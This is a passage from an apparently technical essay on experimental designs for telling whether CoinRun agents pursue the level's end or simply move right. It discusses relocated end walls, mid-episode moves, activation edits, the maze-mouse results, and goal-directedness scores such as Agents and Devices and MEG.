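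The agent has no memory, so the first picture determines the probabilities of its first action. The experimenter can read these directly from the network and average them over a few hundred stretches of ground to allow for differences in scenery. This would reveal a pull too weak to turn the character round, which an experimenter who only watched its path would miss. Suppose the probability of pressing left is 2% in the empty version and 10% in the left version. The character would still run right nearly every time, but the wall would have multiplied the odds of pressing left by more than five.

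### View, coin and distance

The end of the level has to be in the picture, because the agent can't respond to a wall it doesn't see. Placing the end just outside the picture is useful only for finding mistakes in the set-up, since the agent should then give the same probabilities as in the empty version. Moving the end into view one tile at a time is more informative, because it shows how close the end must be before the agent responds. The first few steps provide most of the evidence, since a character that moves right soon leaves the end outside the picture.

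Putting a coin beside the end makes the scene more like training, but the agent might then go left because of the coin. Leaving the coin out removes this possibility, though the worry is small because the coin seems to attract the agent weakly at most. The most demanding test puts the end on the left and the coin on the right, so that an agent going left moves away from the coin and against its usual direction.

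The experimenter could also put an end of the level on each side of the agent. If both are equally far away, an end-seeking agent has no reason to prefer either, so a consistent preference for the right would show how strong its default direction is. Moving the left end closer would test whether distance can overcome that default. Distance should have only a small effect, because training discounts reward by 0.1% per step, so 20 extra steps reduce the value of a coin by about 2%.

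| Arrangement | End-seeking | Rightward maximising | Rightward rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| End in view on the left, with or without a coin beside it | Left | Right | Right |
| End in view on the left, coin in view on the right | Left | Right | Right |
| Ends in view on both sides, equally far away | Either | Right | Right |
| Ends in view on both sides, the left one nearer | Left at least as often as with equal distances | Right | Right |
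| End on the left, out of view | Right | Right | Right |

The two rightward columns are identical, so this test can't distinguish rightward maximising from the rightward rule. It could only show whether the agent seeks the end of the level, wherever it is.

### What marks the end for this agent

The predictions for end-seeking depend on the agent recognising the structure on its left as the end of a level. In training, the end was a tall, left-facing wall on the right of the picture, with a coin beside it. Moving the end to the character's left changes at least one of these features.

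If the experimenter reflects the structure, the character can walk straight up to the wall and the coin, but the wall now faces right. The network may not recognise the wall from that side, just as it may not recognise the permeable wall from its far side. If ordinary levels also have a wall at their left edge, the agent might run away from the reflected wall because it looks like the start of a level.

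If the experimenter copies the structure without reflecting it, the wall still faces left and looks as it did in training, but it now stands between the character and the place where training runs finished. The experimenter can solve this by letting the character pass through the wall. The game shows its levels from the side, so the left edge of a thin wall stays visible even when the character is to the right of it. If an agent walked left through the wall and stopped on the far side, neither rightward description would easily explain its behavior.

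In both cases the wall appears in the left half of the picture, where the network has not been trained to recognise it. The experimenter therefore needs to check whether the network recognises the wall before interpreting what the agent does. The experimenter can use the critic's estimate for this, because it is normally much higher at the end of a level, with or without a coin. If a candidate structure on the left also raises the estimate, some part of the network probably recognises it as an end.

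For example, the critic's estimate might be 70% of the full reward in the empty version and 95% in the right version. A structure that raised the estimate to 90% when placed on the left would keep 20 of the 25 points, or 80% of the effect. If the estimate rose only to 72%, the structure would keep 8% of the effect, and the experimenter should discard it. A stack of crates of the same height would make a good control, because the critic might respond to any tall object.

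Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the policy can use the wall, since the critic's separate layers might recognise something that the policy's layers do not. Still, running past a structure that the agent's critic treated as an end would be much stronger evidence against end-seeking than running past an unrecognised wall. If no candidate passes, running right in this test would hardly count against end-seeking.

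### Training new agents with a clearer marker

An experimenter who finds no usable marker could add one to the levels and train new agents on them. The marker could be a tall striped pole, which looks the same from both sides. The experimenter would place it beside the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, then put it on the agent's left for the test.

To help the network learn to recognise the pole in the left half of the picture, the experimenter could shift the picture sideways by a random amount during training, so that the character is not always in the centre. The pole would then sometimes appear in the left half while still being to the character's right, so the network would never earn a reward for going left.

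The evidence on what makes a marker easy to learn is mixed. In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way, so colour mattered more than shape. For Brown and Young's agents, shape tended to matter more than colour. Image resolution may explain the difference. A Procgen maze can have 25 by 25 squares in a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, so an object one square wide is less than three pixels across and has hardly any visible shape. Brown and Young showed 8 by 8 mazes at 128 by 128 pixels, which made each square roughly 16 pixels wide. If the marker were large and had its own colour and shape, the test would not depend on which of the two the agent learns more easily.

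Results from such agents would be only limited evidence about what the original agents learned. If the new agents went left to the pole, they would show that training with the end always on the right can produce end-seeking. But the original agents had only a wall at the end, which was perhaps too much like other obstacles to be worth learning as a destination. A negative result would apply somewhat better to the original agents. If the new agents ignored a pole that their critics clearly detected, it would be less likely that a plain wall, which is a harder cue, had influenced the original agents' policy.

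Training the original agent further with poles would not avoid the problem, because the result would mix old and new learning, as it did in Brown and Young's two-stage agents. Brown and Young also found that training on one feature could raise or lower an agent's preference for another, so learning about the pole might change how the agent responds to walls.

### Offering several cues and varying the cost

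The agent may have learned to respond to several things that accompanied the reward, but a test with one marker allows only for attraction to the end of the level.

A research group called Team Shard planned to examine this in CoinRun. Its forum post, *team shard status report*, describes a trained agent that the group meant to place in unfamiliar levels to see whether the agent valued only coins, a few of the things that had accompanied coins in training, or all of them. The group's hypothesis, shard theory, mostly predicted the last possibility. The group then turned to text adventures, which it expected to be more informative, and the post contains no results from the CoinRun test.

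A commenter on the post describes a test in which the experimenter offers the agent several cues at once, placed so that going to one means a detour from another, then moves one closer to see whether the agent changes course. If the agent gives up progress towards one cue to reach another, it must value the second to some degree.

In CoinRun, the experimenter could put the end wall on the left, a coin on a ledge above and open ground on the right. Varying the distances would do little to deter the agent, because delay reduces the reward so little. Danger would deter it more, since the agent loses the whole reward if it dies. But if the hazards were on the left, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the agent avoided that side by preference or because it had little practice at moving left. It makes more sense to leave the left side safe and add hazards on the right, beginning with one saw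 that the agent nearly always clears. If the wall attracts the agent, it should go left more often as the right becomes more dangerous. The experimenter also needs to test the same hazards in levels without the wall, because the agent may back away from a saw even when there is no wall to its left.

The results could also show whether the agent's choices are consistent. In Brown and Young's scoring model, the probability of choosing object A, with score *s*_A, over object B is

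*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B))).

If an agent chooses the coin over the wall 88% of the time, the scores of the coin and the wall differ by 2. If it also chooses open ground on the right over the coin 88% of the time, the model implies it will choose the open ground over the wall about 98% of the time. If the actual rate were far from 98%, a single score per cue would not describe the agent, perhaps because its response to the wall depends on what else is in the picture.

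The commenter's rule is more reliable when an agent makes a detour than when it doesn't, because an agent that makes no detour may not recognise the cue. But another commenter doubts that agents trained on CoinRun are more than collections of "if a, do b" heuristics, and such a collection could also produce a detour if it included a reaction that leads the agent to a wall.

The post also describes an agent trained to craft diamond pickaxes in the game Minecraft. When it received a stack of diamonds at the start of a game, it began punching trees and making basic tools instead of going straight to the pickaxes. It seemed to prefer the usual steps to the result, but training had also rewarded those steps, so the agent may have been pursuing what earned it points. CoinRun gives no reward for moving right, so such a reward could not have produced a persistent preference for the right.

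### The mouse and the corner

The closest existing experiment uses mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then moved the cheese to random places. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They also trained the networks mentioned earlier with the cheese somewhere in a region at that corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16.

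Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined 15 of these networks, focusing on one trained with the cheese in a region of 5 by 5 squares. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 where the cheese lay outside that region and the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The region covers at most 4% of a 25 by 25 maze, so a little variation in training was enough to make the mouse respond to cheese in most places. The networks trained on 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the 5 by 5 corner area.

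The mouse's choice was partly predictable. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, while a model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The three were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the point of choice to the cheese, and the number of steps from the point of choice to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was large. The straight-line distance to the cheese improved the predictions even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps, although only steps should matter to a mouse that can't pass through walls. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it.

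Models that used only the distance from the point of choice to the corner predicted the mouse's choice correctly 70.8% to 71.2% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". So the mouse's choice varied with how far away the cheese was, but not detectably with how far away the corner was. One reading is that the mouse goes to the corner by default and nearby cheese interrupts it. This reading is tentative because these are correlations and the distances are related to one another. If CoinRun agents work similarly, the end wall might overcome the rightward default only at close range, so an experimenter should test the wall at one tile away as well as five.

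Mini and colleagues also changed the network's behaviour by editing its activations. In a layer about halfway through the network, they found that 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activations in those channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the most probable action at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes. The action changed in only 11% when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same position. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze, even past real cheese. This worked less well for places further from the path to the upper right corner.

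The same technique might avoid the problem of the wall's two faces in CoinRun. The experimenter could record the activity that an ordinary end wall produces in a hidden layer, then add it to the left side of that layer while the character stands on open ground. The later layers would then receive the signal for a left-facing end wall, regardless of which way a real wall there would face. They might still fail to respond to a signal in an unfamiliar position, so the critic's estimate would again be a useful check.

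The corner result suggests that these networks can learn more than a preferred direction. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, so the corner is always above it and to its right. But the mazes have no loops, and the only path to the corner may run left or down for part of the way. A mouse that only pressed up and right would get stuck in a dead end, so reaching the corner is evidence against the maze's equivalent of the rightward rule. It is not evidence against the equivalent of rightward maximising, because the corner is also as far up and to the right as the mouse can get. The learned corner doesn't have to be on the right. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the cheese mostly in the top left corner of their mazes, their agents learned to go there instead.

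### How much of the maze the mouse sees

According to *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022), every picture the agent sees in Procgen's maze game contains the mouse, the full layout and the cheese. A CoinRun agent sees only a window around its character, which weakens the comparison in two ways.

A CoinRun agent spends most of a long level without its target in view, so training gives it a lot of practice at moving right without a visible target. The mouse gets no such practice because its target is always in view.

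The corner is also easier to learn as a place than the end of a CoinRun level. In full-sized mazes it occupies the same few pixels every time, so the network can learn its position without recognising anything there. Smaller mazes have padding around them, which may shift the corner. The end wall in CoinRun moves across the picture as the character approaches, so the policy must recognise what the wall looks like to head for it as a place. The mouse's preference for the corner is therefore only weak evidence that a CoinRun agent would go to an end on its left.

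Procgen's option to display the full level would make the two games more alike. An experimenter could train new CoinRun agents with that option on, then give them and ordinary agents the same test with the end on the left. If only the agents with the full view went left, the limited view would be a likely reason ordinary agents rely on direction.

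## Moving the agent in the middle of an episode

Instead of rebuilding the end of a level, an experimenter can move the character to a different position during a run. If the agent has no memory, the character's return to where it was heading is very weak evidence that it is determined to get there. Only some new positions can distinguish between the three descriptions.

### Related experiments

A brief search found no experiment that moves an agent trained on CoinRun or any other Procgen game during an episode. Langosco and colleagues illustrate a moved start, but their example is scripted and set in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The imagined agent has memorised one route to a goal. From a random square it wanders for 50 steps, and if it happens to cross its usual route, it follows it to the goal. An observer who saw only the last part might well think the agent had been looking for the goal.

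The closest thing to actually moving the agent mid-episode is a map that Mini and colleagues drew for their maze-solving network. They computed the network's action probabilities with the mouse placed on each open square of a maze, then drew an arrow there whose horizontal part is *P*(right) − *P*(left) and whose vertical part is *P*(up) − *P*(down). Near the cheese, the arrows lead to it. Elsewhere they follow a path towards the top right that stops short of the corner. The method carries over to CoinRun, but the result doesn't, because the mouse sees the whole maze at once.

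Outside Procgen, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved agents trained on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. In some tests, the agent took 10 or 20 random actions in mid-game, or took over from a human or another agent. In another test, the player started on a random free tile, and the standard agent mostly stood still and often ended the episode without covering a line. An agent trained with random starts scored 90% of the normal baseline, so the positions were playable.

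*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) turned such handovers into a standard test. It started 160 agents, across four environments, from the middle of other agents' successful runs. Many common algorithms failed unexpectedly often.

Both studies used environments that stay the same from one episode to the next. CoinRun agents train on 100,000 levels, so they should cope better with a new position. If one stood still after being moved, that would be a capability failure.

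### One level and four moves

In an invented example, a level has 40 tiles, numbered 0 to 39, and each picture shows the character's own tile and six tiles on either side. A jump can clear up to two tiles and land up to one tile higher.

| Tile | What is there |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start |
| 4 | Pit |
| 7 | Saw |
| 19 | Crate, one tile high |
| 22 | The ground rises by two tiles and stays at that height |
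| 26 | Saw |
| 29 | Coin |
| 30 | End wall |
| 31–39 | Open ground, added for the test |

In an ordinary run, the character clears the pit and the first saw, jumps onto the crate, and from there jumps over tiles 20 and 21 onto the higher ground. The character can also walk past the crate, but it then ends up in a pocket on tiles 20 and 21, facing a rise too high to jump, and has to go back to the crate.

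| Move | End-seeking | Rightward maximising | Rightward rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back from tile 24 to tile 2 | Runs right | Runs right | Runs right |
| Forward from tile 2 to tile 24 | Runs right | Runs right | Runs right |
| Past the end wall, to tile 33 | Goes left to the wall, if it recognises it | Runs right | Runs right |
| Into the pocket, to tile 21 | Goes left to the crate, then right | Goes left to the crate, then right | Presses right against the rise |

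### Why recovery proves little

For an agent without memory, the probability of an action *a* depends only on the current picture *o*:

*P*(*a* | *o* and everything earlier) = policy(*a* | *o*).

The move is part of "everything earlier", so it doesn't affect the probabilities of what happens next. If the character is back on tile 2 and the picture is the same as the first time, the rest of the run has the same probabilities as it had then.

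According to *Procgen Benchmark*, a program can save the state of a Procgen game and load it later. If an experimenter saves the game when the character is at tile 2 and loads that state when the character reaches tile 24, the character moves back 22 tiles. For the network, this is the same as playing that part of the level for the first time.

Suppose the agent completes this level 98% of the time, and the experimenter moves it back ten times in one run. The chance that it gets from tile 2 to tile 24 all ten times is at least 0.98^10, or about 82%. This persistence would not show that the agent seeks the end of the level, because a policy that reacts only to the next obstacle would recover just as often.

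Moving the character forward is no more informative, though it can free a stuck agent. Armstrong and colleagues show an agent waiting to the left of some monsters. If someone moved it past them, it would probably run on, whether it seeks the end of the level or follows a rule to move right.

These moves are still useful as checks. If the agent does worse after being moved to a familiar spot than it normally does from there, something about the move has disturbed it. The argument also applies only to familiar pictures. The agent could behave in new ways on a ledge it never visits in ordinary play, but the experimenter would mainly learn whether it has the skill to get down.

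### Past the end wall

At tile 33, the picture covers tiles 27 to 39. The wall is three tiles to the character's left, and the edge of the map is just out of view. With the coin removed, an end-seeking agent should go left to the wall, while an agent that fits either rightward description should run right. In the permeable-wall runs, the agent moved past the end on its own, but here it starts from rest and outside the wall, so neither leftover speed nor the odd picture of a character inside a wall can explain a run to the right.

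For an agent without memory, moving it in the middle of an episode is the same test as placing a wall on its left in mid-level, provided the agent sees the same image in both cases. How the character got there makes no difference. The experimenter therefore has to check here too that the network recognises the wall from its far side.

Mini and colleagues' map would give more detail than a single starting point. The experimenter could put the character on each tile just before and after the wall and subtract the total probability of left-hand actions from that of right-hand actions. A result of +0.8 on tiles 27 to 29 and −0.4 on tiles 31 to 33 would show that the agent tends to move toward the wall from both sides. If the result were +0.8 on all six tiles, the agent would tend to keep moving right even after passing the wall.

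### Into the pocket

At tile 21, the picture contains the crate, the rise and some of the higher ground. A rightward maximiser should walk left to the crate, because that is the only way to get further right. An end-seeking agent should also go left, because the end lies beyond the rise. An agent following a rightward rule should press right and jump against the rise. The pocket can therefore distinguish rightward maximising from the rightward rule, but not from end-seeking.

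An agent could pass this test without pursuing a goal if its rule included a line such as "if a high rise is directly ahead, step back and jump". If training levels sometimes left the character in similar pockets, PPO would have reinforced whatever actions got it out. No published work reports how often that happened in training.

The agent could also escape by luck. Suppose one press moves the character one tile or completes one jump, and a stuck agent walks left 5% of the time, jumps left 5% of the time and jumps right 40% of the time. To escape, it must walk left, jump left onto the crate and then jump right. The probability of that sequence is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.1%. With about 1,000 attempts before the time limit, the agent would escape in roughly 63% of episodes. The experimenter should therefore record how likely the agent is to go left immediately, as well as whether it eventually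 escapes.

A good control is to make the route impossible by placing the crate on tile 18 instead of tile 19, which leaves a three-tile gap to the rise, too wide to jump. The picture hardly changes, so an agent that reacts to the rise or the crate should still go left, while a maximiser that can judge its jumps has no reason to.

The experimenter can also lengthen the detour by extending a platform left from the top of the rise, with just enough room for the character to walk underneath, and moving the crate left by the same amount. If the platform is four tiles long, the crate is six tiles to the character's left, and a character that steps back and jumps only hits its head. If the agent walked straight to the crate, a reaction learned for short retreats would be a much weaker explanation.

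If the detour doesn't fit on one screen, a rightward maximiser without memory can fail the test. With a platform ten tiles long, the crate is on tile 9. A maximiser walking left can still see the rise from tile 16, but from tile 15 the rise is out of view and the tunnel to the right looks open. The agent should then turn round, see the rise again at tile 16, and go back and forth until time runs out. Failure at this distance is therefore no evidence against rightward maximising, and detours of four to six tiles are the most informative.

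If an agent did complete the long detour, the experimenter should look for a cue that kept it going. The 2018 version of the game provides one, a square in the corner that turns black when the character moves left at full speed. An agent could have learned to keep moving in its current direction, using the square to tell that it had turned round.

Comparing detours of different lengths needs some care, because an agent has more chances to slip on a long one. Mini and colleagues dealt with this in mazes by taking the geometric mean of the action probabilities along a path:

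(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

An agent that goes left with 90% probability at each step walks two tiles without interruption in 81% of trials and twelve tiles in only 28%, but the geometric mean of its per-step probabilities is 90% in both cases. If this mean falls sharply as the crate gets farther away, the agent probably responds to the crate only within a limited distance.

### Putting the character down cleanly

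The simplest way to get the character into position is to have a person or a script steer it there, save the game and hand control to the agent. This guarantees that the position can arise in play, and the experimenter can reload the saved game as often as necessary. Editing a position directly would be awkward because Procgen saves games as strings of bytes. Adding the ground beyond the wall and logging the character's position at every step both require changes to the game's source code. The code's notes explain how to add the logging.

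The character should be standing still at the handover. An agent that can't see its velocity may jump too late if it takes over a running character two tiles from a saw. In the 2018 version, the painted squares must match the character's actual speed. Enemies may have moved since the agent last passed, so levels without them are easier to use.

If an agent receives several pictures, the older ones show a different place after a sudden move. Armstrong and colleagues' ACE agent uses the last two pictures and a bar that encodes its action, and the Amidar agents received four pictures at a time. The character should therefore stand idle for a few steps, until new pictures replace the old ones. The experimenter should also stop and restart the character without moving it, to measure the effect of the interruption alone.

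Even a clean move can produce an image that the network handles badly. Witty and colleagues compared the activity of their network's last layer after each change with its activity during training, and the agents did worst where the two differed most. The same comparison would show whether a CoinRun network's activity in the pocket is unusually far from its activity during training. They also found that the network consistently overestimated its future score from positions it wouldn't have reached by itself. Their network wasn't trained with PPO, but the finding is a reason not to treat a high estimate from the critic as proof that the agent recognises where it is.

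### How many trials and agents

Reading the probabilities of the first action takes no repeated runs, only a few hundred versions of the scene with different scenery. Measuring how often the agent completes a detour does take repeated runs, and these are best spread over several separately trained agents. If pass rates vary between agents with a standard deviation *b*, and single runs vary with a standard deviation *w*, then *n* runs on each of *A* agents give an average with a standard error of

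√(*b*²/*A* + *w*²/(*An*)).

Suppose *b* is 20 percentage points and *w* is 50, the maximum for a pass-or-fail result. A thousand runs on one agent give a standard error of about 20 points, while a hundred runs on each of ten agents give about 6.5. Training ten agents would take about 300 hours on a graphics processor, based on the training time that Langosco and colleagues report, so training would take more computing time than the runs.

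### Agents with memory

A recurrent agent's actions depend on its internal state as well as the picture, so moving it back to a part of the level it has already crossed could change its behaviour. An agent that keeps track of how long it has been running might act at tile 2 as though the end were close. All three descriptions still predict that it will run right, so such a change would be evidence about its memory but not its aim. To isolate the effect of the internal state, the experimenter can load the same saved game twice, once with the state from just before the move and once with the state from a run that reached tile 2 normally.

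If the experimenter moves an end-seeking agent from tile 24 to tile 33, past the end wall, its memory could mislead it. Its internal state contains no record of passing the wall, so it may run right to look for an end that is now behind it. Letting the agent walk through a permeable wall is a better test, because it can register the wall in memory on the way.

In the pocket, a recurrent maximiser could keep walking left after the rise had left the picture. A recurrent agent's failure on the long detour would therefore count against rightward maximising, provided a control agent showed that the network could learn such detours. But a recurrent agent could also pass by learning a timer like that of the JERK script for Sonic, which went left for 70 steps whenever its score stopped increasing. Such an agent would push against the rise for a while before turning, and would turn even if there were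 no crate. The comparison is feasible because Cobbe and colleagues trained recurrent CoinRun agents and found similar patterns in their results, though these agents did less well on new levels.

### Random actions during training

The same work by Cobbe and colleagues provides the closest CoinRun evidence on disturbed play. They trained agents on 500 levels and, with probability ε at each step, replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. In a separate experiment, without replacing actions, they varied PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over more actions. Learning was slower, so they doubled the training time to 512 million steps. They ran each setting three times.

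Both changes improved performance on new levels by a similar amount, and by more than any other method Cobbe and colleagues tried, including altering the training pictures and penalising large weights. The team had little success combining the changes with those methods and could not identify why. They expected the benefit to vary between games. They also cite earlier maze experiments in which the related techniques of random starts and "sticky actions" (repeating the agent's previous action with some probability) often failed to stop agents from memorising levels.

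These results don't show what the agents seek, because the measure was again how many levels they completed. The disturbances were also small and hardly ever carried an agent several tiles back. Two of the original game's seven actions push the character left, so if ε were 10%, a random press to the left would occur on about 2.9% of steps. Five in a row would begin about once in 50 million steps, or roughly ten times during training.

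Training with random actions could make the pocket test harder to interpret. A random action can leave the character too close to a rise or on the wrong side of a crate, and PPO then reinforces the actions that get it out. An agent trained this way would be more likely to have learned to step back and jump, so it could escape the two-tile pocket without aiming to get further right.

An experimenter could instead train an agent normally, add random actions only during the test, and record which way the agent moves after each one. But most random actions would leave the character in a familiar place with the end of the level still to its right, where all three descriptions predict that it will run right again.

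## Scoring the behaviour as goal pursuit or as a fixed rule

In the tests so far, an observer has to judge whether a run looks like the pursuit of a goal. Langosco and colleagues wanted to define goal misgeneralization using a calculation instead, so they borrowed a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The method compares how probable the observed behaviour would be if the system were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the system were following some fixed rule. It selects the explanation that makes the behaviour more probable.

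Orseau and colleagues started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. The mechanism explains a falling stone better, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". The policy network in the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without searching ahead. It only reacts to the board, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter explanation than a list of its weights. A CoinRun network also only reacts to its picture, but that alone doesn't settle which explanation suits it.

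### The two mixtures

Orseau and colleagues call a system that pursues a goal an agent and one that follows a fixed rule a device. Since "agent" here already means the trained program, "goal-seeker" will stand for their first term. The method computes two probabilities:

*p*_agt(*τ*) = Σ_*R* *p*_agt(*τ* | *R*) · *η*_agt(*R*)

*p*_dev(*τ*) = Σ_*d* *p*_dev(*τ* | *d*) · *η*_dev(*d*)

Here *τ* is the trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in a run. *R* is a possible goal, expressed as a reward function, and *d* is a possible rule for turning observations into actions. The weights *η*_agt(*R*) and *η*_dev(*d*) are the prior probabilities the observer assigns before seeing the run. *p*_agt(*τ* | *R*) and *p*_dev(*τ* | *d*) are the probabilities that a system with that goal or that rule would produce the run. Each sum covers every goal or every rule on the observer's list, and the result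 is called a mixture.

If the observer initially considers the two explanations equally likely, the probability that the system is a goal-seeker is *p*_agt / (*p*_agt + *p*_dev). Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case where a policy gets low reward in a new environment and *p*_agt exceeds *p*_dev on average over its runs there. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls this definition semi-formal because it does not specify what counts as low. For example, the agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested took the relocated coin in 59% of levels, and the definition does not settle whether that reward is low.

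The method can also rank the goals. After a run, each goal's weight is proportional to *p*_agt(*τ* | *R*) · *η*_agt(*R*). For CoinRun, comparing the two mixtures would give evidence about whether the agent follows a rule to move right, and ranking the goals would give evidence about whether it seeks the end of the level or tries to get as far right as it can.

### Four kinds of run on a grid

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four possible moves. Every accessible square was a possible goal, with equal weight. The model goal-seeker took a best action with probability 1 − ε and another action with probability ε, and the calculation averaged over all values of ε. The devices chose their action based on the type of square in front of them (empty, wall, start or goal), with the same kind of noise.

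The researchers built the runs themselves, so no trained network was involved. In the table, a smaller −ln *p* means the run is more probable under that explanation.

| Run | How the researchers built it | −ln *p*_agt | −ln *p*_dev | Probability of a goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Shortest path from a random start to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | The goal moves, but the run takes the shortest path to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
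| Capability failure | 50 random steps from a random start, joining a memorised route if the run crosses it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | The goal moves, and the run takes the shortest path to its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method separates purposeful runs from aimless ones, as intended. But the low probability for the capability failure doesn't mean that the method found a rule. An observer who guessed among the four moves at random would score 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3, on 50 steps. Neither explanation scored noticeably better than that, and the rule came out ahead only because its score was slightly less bad.

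None of the four runs came from a competent rule-follower, which is the case that matters for CoinRun, but the original experiments by Orseau and colleagues included some. For a system that ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation scored 18.0 and the goal-seeker explanation scored 37.5 (lower is better). The device explanation also scored better for a system that turned whenever it met a wall. For a system that went straight to a coloured balloon, the goal-seeker explanation scored better, with 11.3 against 18.2.

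Langosco and colleagues report no such score for CoinRun. They warn that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The devices would also be a problem, because a device is a table with one entry for each observation, and almost every picture in a run of CoinRun is new. If each picture had its own entry and all 15 actions were equally likely beforehand, the device mixture would predict the agent's actions on new pictures no better than random guessing, so almost any sensible goal would score higher. The experimenter would have to group the pictures into kinds, such as "pit ahead" or "enemy approaching", and the choice of groups could determine the result.

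### A corridor with 40 cells

In an invented example, a character with four possible actions crosses a corridor of 40 cells without a mistake. Each cell has only one best action, both explanations allow for the same amount of noise, and only one goal and one set of responses fit the run. The noise then cancels out, so the result depends only on the priors.

If each of the 40 cells is equally likely to be the goal, "last cell" has a prior of 1/40. If all the cells look the same, a rule needs only one response, so there are four possible rules and the correct one has a prior of 1/4, which is 10 times the prior of "last cell".

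If the corridor contains pits, saws, steps and enemies, the character meets six kinds of view. A rule must assign one of four responses to each, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible rules, and the right one has a prior of 1/4,096. The prior for "last cell" is still 1/40, so the odds favour the goal by about 102 to 1.

| Kinds of sight | Prior of the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 10 to 1 for the rule |
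| 2 | 1/16 | 2.5 to 1 for the rule |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1.6 to 1 for the goal |
| 6 | 1/4,096 | 102 to 1 for the goal |

Each new kind of obstacle that the character clears quadruples the odds in favour of goal pursuit over a fixed rule. The method penalises a rule for every response it specifies, but penalises a goal-seeker only for specifying its goal. It works out the goal-seeker's best actions from full knowledge of the game, without penalising it for that knowledge.

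This is why clearing unfamiliar levels would raise the goal score, even though all three descriptions require the same skill at jumping. The 102 to 1 figure reflects how briefly someone who already knows the game can describe the run, and is not evidence that the network contains a goal.

Orseau and colleagues noticed a version of this problem. They considered a prior that takes computation time into account, and warned that everything might then look like a goal-seeker, because goal-seekers are given the Bellman equation (the standard recursion for finding the best action) without a penalty. They suggested what amounts to squaring the prior of each goal. In the corridor, 1/40 would become 1/1,600, and the goal's lead with six kinds of sight would shrink from 102:1 to about 2.6:1.

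The assumption of equal noise matters just as much. The 2018 experiments used a single noise level for the goal-seeker but let a device have separate action probabilities for each kind of observation. With one kind of observation and 39 moves to the right, their formula for devices gives 3! × 39! / 42!, or 1/11,480. The goal-seeker's formula, without the option of switching goals, gives 1/40 for the run, and multiplying by the prior of 1/40 gives 1/1,600. The scores now favour goal pursuit by about 7 to 1, although the run consists of 39 identical button presses.

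### Distance to the right as a goal

The result also depends on which goals are on the list. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say their wall-following system "wants to avoid walls", but their list contained only four coloured balloons. Goal pursuit scored worse than a fixed rule partly because no goal on the list matched what the system did.

"Get as far right as possible" can go on the list of goals as easily as any place, with the character's horizontal position as its reward function. This makes 41 goals in the corridor. Reaching the last cell and getting as far right as possible fit the run equally well, because the last cell is the furthest right. With six kinds of sight, the odds for goal pursuit rise to about 200 to 1, and these two goals share that probability equally. The method would then classify an agent that moves right as goal-directed even if it had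 never had to make a detour.

This fits how Langosco and colleagues use the term, since they treat "move right" as an objective the CoinRun agent might have. It also means calling CoinRun a case of goal misgeneralization doesn't rule out a rightward rule in the sense used here.

Behaviour in new situations can outweigh prior odds of 200 to 1. Suppose the character is in a pocket that it can leave only by going left first, and it presses right ten times. With 5% noise spread evenly over the three other actions, the probability of this is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, under a rule to press right. Under a model maximiser, it is (0.05/3)¹⁰, or less than one in 10¹⁷.

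However, the model maximiser can find the way out of the pocket, and a trained network may not be able to. An agent that has the goal of getting further right but can't work out the detour would also press right, so the calculation would wrongly score it as having no goal.

### Later measures

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, which drops the comparison with devices. For a given goal *U*, they construct a range of model policies that pursue *U* with different levels of competence but are otherwise as random as possible. MEG measures how much better the best of these predicts the actual behaviour than uniform guessing does:

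MEG_*U*(*π*) = max_*π′* E_*π* [ Σ_*t* ( ln *π′*(*a*_*t* | *s*_*t*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *π* is the policy under study, *π′* is one of the model policies, *a*_*t* is the action in situation *s*_*t*, *n* is the number of available actions, and E_*π* is the average over runs of *π*. In their simplest example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does scores ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

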